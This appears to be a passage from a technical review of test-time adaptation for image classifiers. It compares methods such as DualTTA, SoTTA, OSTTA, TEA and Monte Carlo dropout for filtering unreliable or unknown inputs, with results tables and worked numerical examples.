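Phuong, Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, report that on PACS, where the style of the pictures changes, DeYO used 28% of the inputs and only 15% were correctly predicted. Both figures appear to be shares of all inputs, because the paper's ImageNet-C figures are: DeYO selected 13.7% of those inputs, and 9.2% were both selected and correct. That would mean about 54% of the labels selected on PACS were right. A chart in the same paper instead shows about 30% selected and 20%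 correct, or two-thirds right.

Both figures are below the unadapted network's 72.3% average accuracy on PACS. Unless the count comes from an unusually difficult pair of styles, the filter chose labels no more reliable than a random selection.

Phuong and colleagues' method, DualTTA, adds a test that changes the style but keeps the content. Like SICL, DualTTA adds noise to the channel statistics. It does this in an early or middle layer and measures how much probability the predicted class loses. It then combines the two tests.

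| | Style change costs less than 0.7 | Style change costs more than 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling costs more than 0.4 | Probably right: lower the entropy | Not used |
| Shuffling costs less than 0.4 | Not used | Probably wrong: raise the entropy |

Suppose the network labels a sketch "horse" with a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.80 after the style change and 0.30 after shuffling. The drops are 0.10 and 0.60, so DualTTA lowers the entropy as usual. The network labels another sketch "dog" at 0.95, which falls to 0.10 after the style change but only to 0.80 after shuffling. Here DualTTA raises the entropy, which reverses the gradient and lowers the logit for "dog". It gives such inputs half the normal weight in the loss.

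The threshold for the style change is lenient, since a prediction can fall from 0.95 to 0.30 and still count as stable. The noise scales with how much the channel statistics vary within the batch, so a batch of one image would receive no noise, and the method could never mark its prediction as probably wrong.

On 50,000 ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, 71% of the labels judged "probably right" were right and 82% of those judged "probably wrong" were wrong. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, at severity 5, the three unadapted networks in the paper were wrong on 64% to nearly 100% of images with this noise.

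The next table shows average accuracy on ColoredMNIST, PACS and Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles.

| Average accuracy (%) | ColoredMNIST | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5 | 72.3 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 56.5 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
| DeYO | 78.0 | 75.2 | 59.1 |
| DualTTA | 82.1 | 76.0 | 61.5 |
| DualTTA without the shuffling test | 74.6 | 75.8 | 61.2 |
| DualTTA without the style test | 79.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 |
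| DualTTA without the "probably wrong" inputs | 80.7 | 75.5 | 61.1 |

The shuffling test matters most on ColoredMNIST, where colour misleads the network, and the style test matters most on PACS and Office-Home. Learning from the "probably wrong" inputs added 1.5 points on ColoredMNIST and about half a point on the other two. Phuong and colleagues stress that DualTTA beat DeYO by 2.4 points on Office-Home, but it beat Tent, which uses every input, by only 0.4 points. Careful selection seems to add little for changes of style. On the worst group of Waterbirds, DualTTA got 72.5% and DeYO 72.0%.

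Results on ImageNet-C depended on the network. DualTTA beat EATA by 2.7 points on a batch-normalised ResNet-50 and by 0.6 on a transformer, but EATA beat DualTTA by 3.6 points on a group-normalised ResNet-50. DeYO did worse than EATA on all three, although it did better in its original paper. The two papers used different learning rates, and their set-ups must differ in other ways too, because the unadapted batch-normalised ResNet-50 got 0.8% right in one and 18.0% in the other. Phuong and colleagues ran each ImageNet-C experiment three times with the same random seed, so the repeats cannot reveal the kind of variation that affected DeYO.

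### Large gradients can imitate a large drop

Shamsi, Becirovic and colleagues (2024), in *ETAGE*, give another reason why PLPD can be high. When an input changes slightly, the predicted probability changes by roughly the size of the input change, times the size of the gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. If a prediction is very sensitive to its input, its probability can therefore drop a lot even if shape played no special role. ETAGE rejects inputs with large gradients before it applies the shuffling test.

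The argument is only suggestive, because the approximation holds only for small changes and shuffling a picture is a very large one. It also assumes that the gradient with respect to the input is proportional to the gradient with respect to the parameters, which need not be true. The printed selection rule keeps inputs with high entropy, but the paper's text makes clear that the method removes them.

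Using CLIP on 11 corruptions at severity 5, ETAGE averaged 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 89.2% for SAR and 87.4% for DeYO. On CIFAR-100-C, it averaged 74.6%, compared with 74.1% for DeYO. Its largest gains over DeYO were 7.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, for JPEG compression, and 3.8 points on CIFAR-100-C, for Gaussian noise, though it did slightly worse than DeYO on two other kinds of noise in CIFAR-100-C. ETAGE also needs a threshold on gradient size, which SAR avoided because typical gradients differ so much between networks and corruptions.

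### What each check assumes

The shuffling test assumes that the true evidence depends on how the picture is arranged and the misleading evidence does not. How well this works depends on the network. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) shuffled clear photographs and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% on a 3 × 3 grid and 28% on a 6 × 6 grid. CLIP kept 96% and 76%, about the same as people did. DeYO's 4 × 4 grid lies between the two, so a PLPD threshold of 0.3 probably rejects more correct predictions from CLIP than from such a ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues also warn that shuffling creates artificial block edges, which could lower the predicted class's probability even if shape did not matter.

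The kind of image matters too. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A field is still recognisable after shuffling, so the shuffling test would tend to reject correct labels on aerial images. On tissue slides, it could not separate a diagnosis based on the colour of diseased cells from one based on a tint added by the hospital's scanner, because both colours survive shuffling. The style test could do worse. It assumes that colour and contrast do not affect the class, so it might train the network away from a correct diagnosis based on colour.

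The idea behind these tests could also work on text, sound or tables, but these papers tried it only on images. Each new kind of data would need a change to the input that removes the real evidence and leaves the misleading evidence in place. Shuffling the words of a film review, for example, would leave real evidence such as "dreadful" intact, so the test would reject many correct judgements. Choosing a suitable change requires knowing in advance which evidence is real. The gradient check doesn't require this and could apply to any network, but it detects sensitivity rather than misleading evidence.

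Shuffling also takes a little extra computation. On 50,000 noisy images, DeYO took 114 seconds and EATA took 97. The difference is small because DeYO runs the shuffled copy only for inputs that pass the entropy filter. *Sparse MLLM Anchors, Dense Adaptation* (2026) likewise runs a confidence test before the shuffling test, which takes more computation. Before shipping, the maker of the roadside camera could check whether the extra pass is worthwhile by adding artificial fog to labelled photographs, shuffling them, and seeing whether wrong predictions that pass the entropy filter lose less probability than right ones. If the two groups lose about the same amount, no PLPD threshold will help.

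## How are inputs that belong to no known class kept out?

The shuffling and style tests check what a prediction depends on, but they assume that one of the network's labels is right. In a real stream, some pictures fit none of the labels. The roadside camera's network has 1,000 classes, and sooner or later the camera will photograph something outside them, such as a delivery robot. A wet leaf may cover the lens, or somebody may hold up an image designed to cause errors. Researchers call an input from an unknown class an open-set input.

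Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes even when none fits. Entropy minimisation then makes the network more certain of a label that cannot be right. In a network with batch normalisation, inputs from unknown classes also distort the mean and variance that the network applies to known-class inputs in the same batch. Excluding the unknown-class inputs from the update does not correct this, because the network has already used the distorted values to make its predictions.

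### SoTTA

Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the damage in *SoTTA* using five kinds of stream. The benign stream contains only corrupted pictures of known classes. Each of the others adds an equal number of foreign images: other objects (near), handwritten digits (far), images altered to cause errors (attack) or random pixels (noise). The table shows accuracy on the benign pictures alone, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. RoTTA is an earlier method that also learns from a class-balanced memory but has no confidence threshold.

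| Accuracy (%) | Benign | Near | Far | Attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Batch statistics only | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
| Tent | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 78.3 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 80.0 |

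Random pixels lowered the accuracy of the batch-statistics method, which learns no weights, by 23.6 points. Tent lost 28.9 points, so most of its loss probably comes from the distorted statistics. EATA did worst on this stream despite its entropy filter. In a preliminary study, Gong and colleagues found that the filters of EATA and SAR rejected about a third of the foreign inputs, while SoTTA's rejected 99.98%.

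SoTTA keeps a memory of 64 images and stores an input only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which is 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C. Each new image replaces a random one from the class with the most images in memory, so a new image predicted to be in that class can only replace another from the same class. This limits how much of the memory foreign inputs can fill, because they tend to receive the same few labels, especially when they are random pixels. If the network labels every noise image a frog, those images can fill the frog class's share of the memory but can't crowd out the ships.

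After every 64 inputs, SoTTA updates running averages of the normalisation statistics from the memory, with a weight of 0.2 on the new values. It then lowers the entropy of its predictions on the stored images, using the same sharpness-aware update as SAR. The running averages protect the normalisation of ordinary pictures from the other inputs in their batch. RoTTA also uses running averages, which may be why it handles noise well without a threshold.

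Gong and colleagues removed SoTTA's parts in turn to see what each one contributes.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Benign | Near | Far | Attack | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 34.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Sharpness-aware update only | 82.6 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 83.4 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| All but the sharpness-aware update | 69.8 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
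| All but the class balance | 82.3 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| All but the threshold | 82.2 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Full SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

The threshold adds 2.3 points on average, helping most against digits and unknown objects and not at all on the benign stream. The sharpness-aware update adds 24 points. With the threshold alone, the network did far worse than with no adaptation, even on the benign stream, so a strict confidence filter does not protect against collapse.

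Even with two random images for every ordinary one, SoTTA's accuracy was 78.6%, while Tent's fell to 25.0%. On larger problems, its advantage depends on what the foreign inputs look like. On ImageNet-C it reached 39.8% on the benign stream and 39.0% with random pixels, but only 27.9% when the stream contained CIFAR-100 pictures, almost the same as SAR's 27.6%. SoTTA's confidence threshold on ImageNet-C is only 0.33, which probably lets through many pictures of real objects. A threshold also cannot stabilise every objective. When other researchers added two loss terms to SoTTA, its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell below that of batch statistics.

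Gong and colleagues put ODIN, an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs, in front of each adaptation method, and average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. EATA gained much more on the noise stream, from 36.0% to 50.8%, but was still less accurate than the unadapted network. Choosing ODIN's threshold required labelled test batches, and the search took over 20,000 times as long as the adaptation.

### Comparing confidence before and after adaptation

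A method can compare the adapted model with the original instead of setting a threshold. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) do this in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*. Their method, which later papers call OSTTA, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, runs each input through both models, and compares the probabilities they give to the class the original predicts. An input goes into the update if the adapted model's probability is at least as high as the original's.

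For example, if the original model labels a foggy bridge "geyser" with a probability of 0.80 and the adapted model gives "geyser" 0.65, the filter rejects the picture. If the probability of "ship" for a foggy ship rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the filter admits the picture, although both models give the ship a lower confidence than the bridge.

Entropy minimisation pushes up the probability of every input's leading class, but that probability can still fall because it also moves with the updates from thousands of other inputs. Lee, Das and colleagues compared the gradients of inputs with the same predicted class. Gradients from correctly classified inputs pointed in similar directions, while those from misclassified inputs agreed with them less. The correct majority therefore tends to raise the probabilities of correct predictions, and can cancel the increase that a misclassified input's own update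 gives its wrong class. The level of confidence does not show whether a probability will rise or fall, because some inputs start with high confidence for bad reasons.

In a test of this idea, Tent ran through the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions 50 times without a reset, and each score was used to rank its predictions. AUROC is the percentage chance that a random correct prediction scores above a random wrong one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. The change in confidence had an AUROC of 89.42, compared with 58.29 for the adapted model's confidence.

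Part of that gap probably arose because Tent had badly damaged the model. After 50 rounds, the adapted model misclassified 45.8% of the pictures, compared with 18.3% for the original. When the adapted model gives less probability to the original model's answer, that answer was often correct. The original model's confidence would have been a stronger baseline than the damaged model's.

The same doubt applies to the results on streams with unknown classes, where half of each batch was corrupted house numbers (SVHN-C). After 50 rounds of Tent, the AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from unknown ones was 83.5 for the change in confidence, 56.3 for energy and 50.8 for confidence. When misclassified known inputs also counted as inputs to reject, the AUROCs were 88.2, 54.7 and 51.9, respectively.

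The next table shows how the filter affected accuracy on these mixed streams. A round is one pass through the 15 corruptions, and the errors are for known classes only.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, 1 round | CIFAR-10-C, 50 rounds | CIFAR-100-C, 1 round | CIFAR-100-C, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.27 | 18.27 | 46.75 | 46.75 |
| Batch statistics only | 15.73 | 15.73 | 42.67 | 42.67 |
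| Tent | 27.80 | 85.22 | 45.26 | 85.22 |
| Tent with the filter | 14.94 | 15.77 | 39.62 | 42.57 |
| EATA | 25.52 | 82.05 | 54.22 | 98.75 |
| EATA with the filter | 14.92 | 15.65 | 39.58 | 42.47 |

The filter prevented the collapse in every case. (Tent's 50-round error is the same to two decimals on both datasets, so one figure may be a copying error.) However, learning with Tent improved on batch statistics by only 0.8 and 3.1 points after one round, and by almost nothing after 50. The filter therefore makes entropy minimisation safe over a long open-set stream, but not useful. SWR, a method that updates all the weights, still had an error of 72.6% on CIFAR-10-C with unknown classes, down from 90.6% without the filter. The second forward pass raised the time per batch from 18 to 27 milliseconds.

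### Protecting the update is not the same as rejecting the input

A camera should also recognise the delivery robot as unknown, but a method that protects accuracy on known classes may still label the robot with confidence. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) measures both accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown inputs, using an equal mix of CIFAR-10-C and corrupted house numbers. Detection is measured by AUROC, the chance that a known input ranks above an unknown one.

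| Method | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC, known against unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.74 | 77.89 |
| Tent | 85.26 | 70.02 |
| SoTTA | 86.28 | 68.13 |
| OSTTA | 85.13 | 74.48 |
| SAR | 85.46 | 80.91 |
| UniEnt, added to Tent | 84.64 | 87.22 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.08 | 83.01 |

SoTTA had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC, almost ten points below the unadapted network's. It keeps unknown inputs out of the update, but its objective has no term to keep the network's confidence on them low when the shared parameters change. UniEnt lowers the entropy of inputs it classifies as known and raises the entropy of those it classifies as unknown. This gave the best separation between the two groups, with accuracy 0.6 points lower than Tent's.

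The last row is Li and Shelhamer's own baseline, which replaces the softmax with sigmoid outputs. These give each class its own probability between 0 and 1, so all of them can be low when an input fits no class. The change raised Tent's AUROC by 13 points. It requires fine-tuning the final layer on training data, which the camera's maker could do before shipping.

Li and Shelhamer set the entropy threshold for rejecting inputs at the value that gave the highest average of two rates, correct labels on known inputs and correct rejections of unknown ones. At that threshold, SoTTA correctly labelled 73.0% of known inputs and rejected 44.0% of unknown ones, while UniEnt+, a variant of UniEnt, correctly labelled 64.9% and rejected 90.1%. A camera using SoTTA would therefore accept more than half of unknown objects, and one using UniEnt+ would fail to label about a third of known objects correctly.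 Li and Shelhamer also found that the share of unknown inputs strongly affects existing methods, and in a real stream that share will not stay at one half.

### Energy or entropy as a gate

Methods such as UniEnt need a gate, a rule that sorts each batch into known and unknown inputs before the update. Energy looks well suited to this because low energy marks familiar inputs. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe UniEnt as fitting two overlapping bell curves to the energies. They tested energy and entropy as gates on a WideResNet-40, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight for each score.

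| Inputs sorted correctly (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, best threshold | 75.98 | 70.15 | 59.90 | 67.08 |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.43 | 68.79 | 60.54 | 65.42 |
| Two bell curves | 74.73 | 70.74 | 59.23 | 55.42 |

Entropy was slightly better on three datasets and energy on one, and the difference never exceeded 1.7 points. Both scores wrongly classed between a quarter and two-fifths of the inputs as known or unknown. The bell curves need no labels, but on ImageNet-C they were only a little better than guessing would be on an even mix of known and unknown inputs.

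Energy probably loses its advantage because distribution shift makes even inputs from known classes unfamiliar. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TEA*, found that the energy of a test set rises sharply as its distribution moves away from the training data. A bridge in thick fog may therefore have as high an energy as a delivery robot in clear air. Entropy has a similar weakness. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that the entropies of CIFAR-10-C images overlap with those of random noise and house numbers.

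Gate errors do more harm when the method also trains on the rejected inputs. If the gate mistakes the bridge for an unknown object, UniEnt trains the model to be less certain about it instead of skipping it. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) reports that UniEnt's gate, which relies on knowledge from the original training data, mistook more than half of the known inputs for unknown ones on a continual CIFAR-100-C stream. Another gate in the same experiments was accurate for about 300 batches, then deteriorated as errors accumulated.

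Zhao and colleagues found that entropy minimisation can also make unknown inputs harder to separate from known ones. The largest logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the predicted class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Most methods leave the final layer's weights fixed, so entropy minimisation can raise confidence either by turning the features towards the class's weight vector or by lengthening them. In their experiments the features grew longer for all inputs, including unknown ones, which weakens the contrast that a gate depends on. Their method, ROSETTA, therefore rewards a smaller angle for inputs judged to be known and shorter features for those judged to be unknown. COME restricts the length of the logit vector for a related reason.

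Other methods try to make the gate more informative. AEO, from *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025), weights inputs by their distance from an entropy threshold, so ambiguous inputs have little influence. According to the paper, the energy penalty of Liu and colleagues does not transfer to this setting because it requires knowing in advance which inputs are unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines an uncertainty measure with a comparison of each input to a typical representation of each class.

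The change in energy when an input's highest score is cut may also be more informative than the energy itself. In *ΔEnergy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the highest similarity score to a low value in models that match pictures to text, then measured how far the energy moved. This separated known from unknown inputs much better than energy alone. The three inputs from the earlier example show why this could work. Cutting the top logit to 0 raises the energy by 2.0 for input C, 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. Input A had the lowest energy, but its second-highest logit was nearly as large as its highest, so cutting the highest changes the energy little.

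### Lowering energy as the training objective

TEA minimises energy instead of entropy. Lowering the energy of the test inputs makes them more typical of what the model represents. However, a model could lower its energy everywhere by raising all its logits, without learning anything about fog. TEA prevents this by also raising the energy of artificial images.

To make an artificial image, TEA starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy, adding a little fresh noise at each step. The results are inputs that the current model treats as typical. TEA then updates the normalisation scales and shifts to reduce

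average energy of the test inputs − average energy of the artificial images.

The two terms balance when the model gives both groups the same energy. At that point, the images it treats as typical should resemble the test data.

Yuan and colleagues argue that TEA avoids the overconfidence of entropy minimisation because it does not sharpen the probabilities directly. The gradient only partly supports this. A step that lowers the energy raises each logit in proportion to its class's probability, so the most probable class's logit rises most. For the foggy bridge in the first section, one step of size 1 on the logits raises the probability of "geyser" from 0.665 to 0.759, slightly more than the entropy step did. Any protection against overconfidence must therefore come from another part of the method, most likely the artificial images, whose energy the update raises.

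In their measurements on CIFAR-10, TEA did improve calibration, with a lower ECE than the unadapted network, while Tent made calibration worse. TEA also improved accuracy, as the next table shows for a WideResNet-28-10 with batch normalisation.

| Accuracy at severity 5 (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.47 | 35.39 | 21.21 |
| Batch statistics only | 79.56 | 60.06 | 27.74 |
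| Tent | 81.41 | 63.09 | 26.31 |
| EATA | 79.59 | 60.24 | 27.28 |
| SAR | 79.77 | 62.95 | 28.21 |
| TEA | 83.34 | 65.10 | 31.67 |

TEA adapted on every input and gained about 4 to 5 points over batch statistics. It was less reliable when the style of the pictures changed. On PACS, a network trained on cartoons averaged 34.0% accuracy on the other three styles without adaptation, 30.1% with TEA and 25.7% with Tent.

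These experiments contain no unknown classes, and TEA does not filter its inputs. On an open-set stream it would lower the energy of the delivery robot along with that of the foggy bridges, making the robot look more familiar and harder for the camera to reject with an energy threshold. Generating the artificial images also takes a lot of computation, because every step needs a gradient for every pixel. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) avoids that computation with an objective that weights each gradient by relative differences in energy.

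### Inputs made to mislead

Anyone who can submit inputs to an adapting model can try to degrade its answers for everyone else, because all users share the updated parameters and, within a batch, the normalisation statistics. In the attack stream of Gong and colleagues, the accuracy of a model that updated only its batch statistics fell from 78.4% to 55.9%, so the harm does not require learning from false labels.

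Confidence filters are a weak defence against these attack images. SoTTA's accuracy on the attack stream was 84.5% with its threshold and 84.3% without it. Gong and colleagues had observed that most foreign inputs get skewed predictions, but the attack images did not, so they lack one of the signs SoTTA relies on. SoTTA did better on this stream than on the benign one, probably because the attack images were altered copies of ordinary test pictures and still carried useful information. The result shows that SoTTA can withstand one kind of attack, but not how it would cope with an attack designed to get past its filter.

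*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studied a more realistic threat, in which the attacker cannot see other users' inputs. It lists confidence thresholds among four promising defences. The other three, which CoTTA already uses, are training on altered copies of each input, averaging the weights over time and randomly restoring some of the original weights.

*MedBN* (2024) protects the statistics directly by using the median of a batch instead of the mean, because a few extreme values move the median much less. It can be added to most adaptation methods, and in its experiments earlier defences had limited effect. The median offers less protection once misleading inputs make up half of the batch, as they did in SoTTA's attack stream. The camera could also keep its original weights and return to them whenever the adapted model does worse on a small stored set of labelled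 pictures.

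## What does Monte Carlo dropout add?

Confidence, entropy and energy all come from one pass through one network, so none of them shows whether a slightly different network would have given the same answer. Training several networks and comparing them would show this, but a roadside camera may have room for only one. Monte Carlo dropout imitates the comparison with a single network by running each input several times with random units switched off. (A unit is one of the numbers that a layer passes on to the next.)

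### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random share of the units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. At prediction time, developers normally switch dropout off and scale the weights down to compensate for the extra active units.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time and running each input through the network several times. Each pass drops a different set of units, giving a slightly different network. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout before every layer of weights approximately fits a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over possible networks rather than a single network. The passes sample networks from that distribution. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread shows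 how uncertain the model is.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated this with a network trained on handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in 12 steps and ran each version 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images near the change from 1 to 5, the softmax probabilities of the competing classes varied widely between passes, although a single pass could give a very high value. They would expect a model to request a human label in such cases. They also found that ten passes gave a reasonable estimate.

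### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input itself. If the fog is so thick that a bridge and a pier look identical, more training data would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. The usual way to separate the two compares entropies:

entropy of the average prediction (total) = average entropy of the passes (aleatoric) + mutual information (epistemic).

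Within one pass the network is fixed, so the formula attributes any remaining entropy to the input. The mutual information is the difference between the other two terms. It is zero when all passes give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in active learning and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

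Suppose that the ordinary pass labels a foggy picture "geyser" with a confidence of 0.91, and four dropout passes give these probabilities:

| Pass | Geyser | Bridge | Ship | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Average prediction | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

The total uncertainty is 0.92. The four entropies average 0.71, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.21 is epistemic. The ordinary pass gives the highest probability to "geyser", but the average gives it to "bridge", perhaps because "geyser" depends on a few units that dropout often removes. Self-training with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have used this picture.

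The split is less clean than the formula implies. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance. With two classes, a model might give equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1 for the first class, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Its mutual information is only 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. A model that has narrowed the probability down to either 0 or 1 scores the full 0.69, although it has ruled out every value in between. The aleatoric part is an average over the model's own uncertain distribution, so it is also unreliable when epistemic uncertainty is high.

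*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) therefore splits the variance for each class instead. In the example, the variance for "geyser" is 0.24, of which 0.15 is aleatoric and 0.09 epistemic. The epistemic share depends on the measure, since it is 37% here and 23% under the entropy split. The paper also cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the inputs have appreciable aleatoric uncertainty, as foggy pictures do.

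The mutual information from M passes also cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.39 for four passes, while the total entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9. A few passes can therefore show that a model is unsure, but not how unsure it is among many classes.

### The agreement rule

BiTTA, Lee and colleagues' method for adaptation with yes/no feedback, uses dropout both to pick inputs for a person to judge and to decide which of the others are safe for self-training. To decide whether an input is safe, it averages the softmax outputs of four dropout passes and checks whether the top class matches the one predicted by the ordinary pass. If so, BiTTA uses that class as a pseudo-label and trains the model to raise the class's average probability across dropout passes. If not, it leaves the input out of self-training, as it would for the picture in the example.

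The agreement rule has no confidence threshold. It can accept a prediction at 0.40 and reject one at 0.91, so it doesn't need retuning when the model's general level of confidence drifts. It beat every fixed threshold that Lee and colleagues tried. Using only this rule, without feedback, BiTTA reached 82.6% on CIFAR-10-C with changing corruptions, compared with 78.4% for batch statistics alone and 81.7% for SoTTA, which uses a threshold of 0.99. The advantage over a good threshold method is about one point, and some of it may come from BiTTA updating all the weights and training three times on each batch.

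Lee and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable on inputs where the two predictions agreed and was low and erratic where they disagreed. Some predictions were right even where the two disagreed, so BiTTA ignores those inputs instead of training against their predicted labels.

Agreement across passes shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. A fully collapsed model gives the same class on every pass, as it does for every SICL style variant, so the rule would admit every input just when learning does the most harm.

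### Calibration, substitutes and cost

On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.062 for the average of the dropout passes, compared with 0.100 for ordinary softmax confidence. Most of the improvement comes from averaging, since the ECE was 0.142 with a single dropout pass, worse than ordinary confidence, and 0.064 with four. The highest probability in an average cannot exceed the average of the passes' highest probabilities (0.51 and 0.73 in the example above). Averaging therefore lowers confidence, which improves calibration when a model is overconfident but would worsen it when a model is underconfident.

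Lee and colleagues also replaced dropout with other ways of estimating uncertainty and ran the whole method again, including the feedback.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.20 |
| Ordinary confidence | 85.90 |
| Ensemble | 85.50 |
| Altered copies of the input | 19.07 |

Dropout gained only 1.3 points over ordinary confidence. The ordinary prediction always agrees with itself, so if the rest of the method stayed the same, the ordinary-confidence version admitted every unlabelled input and still lost little. Elsewhere in the paper, removing dropout entirely lowers accuracy by 2.56 points, which also suggests a modest benefit. The last row reflects a collapse in accuracy with altered copies, from 66.2% on the first corruption to about 12% at the end, little better than guessing among ten classes. This shows that one version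 of BiTTA was unstable, but it doesn't show that altered copies are always a poor guide to uncertainty.

BiTTA took 4.19 seconds per batch on Tiny-ImageNet-C, compared with 1.03 for a version of Tent that also received feedback and 0.33 for batch statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C it used 8,304 MB of graphics memory, compared with 3,246 MB for Tent. Processing the batch in smaller pieces reduced BiTTA's memory use to 2,841 MB. Dropout accounts for only part of this time and memory. BiTTA trains through the dropout passes, so it has to store their intermediate results, and on Tiny-ImageNet-C it trains five times on each batch. On CIFAR-10-C, training once instead of three times lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. A camera that used dropout only as a selection score would need four extra forward passes but no gradients for them, so it would use much less memory.

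### Is the score really epistemic?

Lee and colleagues attribute dropout's advantage to its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. However, BiTTA ranks inputs by the average probability that the dropout passes give to the class predicted by the ordinary pass, which is 0.40 for "geyser" in the example. This score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, as two invented inputs with two classes show.

| | Four dropout passes, probability of class 1 | BiTTA's score | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
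|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture too blurred to tell | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Clear picture of an unfamiliar kind | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

Both pictures get the same score, although the model would learn much more from a label for the second. BiTTA could compute the mutual information from the passes it already runs. Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is reasonable for self-training, because the pseudo-label for an uncertain prediction is just as likely to be wrong whichever kind is responsible.

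### Networks trained without dropout

The Bayesian argument covers networks trained with dropout, but many image networks, including the standard ResNets, are trained without it. Lee and colleagues insert dropout after the residual blocks (groups of layers in a ResNet), and their training description doesn't mention dropout. If a network was trained without dropout, randomly removing units at test time measures its robustness to damage rather than sampling from a fitted distribution over networks. The resulting scores can still be useful, as BiTTA's results suggest, but they no longer have a clear Bayesian interpretation.

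The dropout rate, the share of units to switch off, then acts as an implicit threshold. At a rate of 0 every pass is identical and no input looks uncertain, while at a high rate the passes disagree even on easy inputs. In one regression experiment by Gal and Ghahramani, networks trained with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty, but their weights had adjusted to the rate during training. BiTTA uses 0.3 on CIFAR and PACS and 0.1 on larger problems such as ImageNet-C. It therefore avoids a confidence threshold but needs a dropout rate that suits the dataset.

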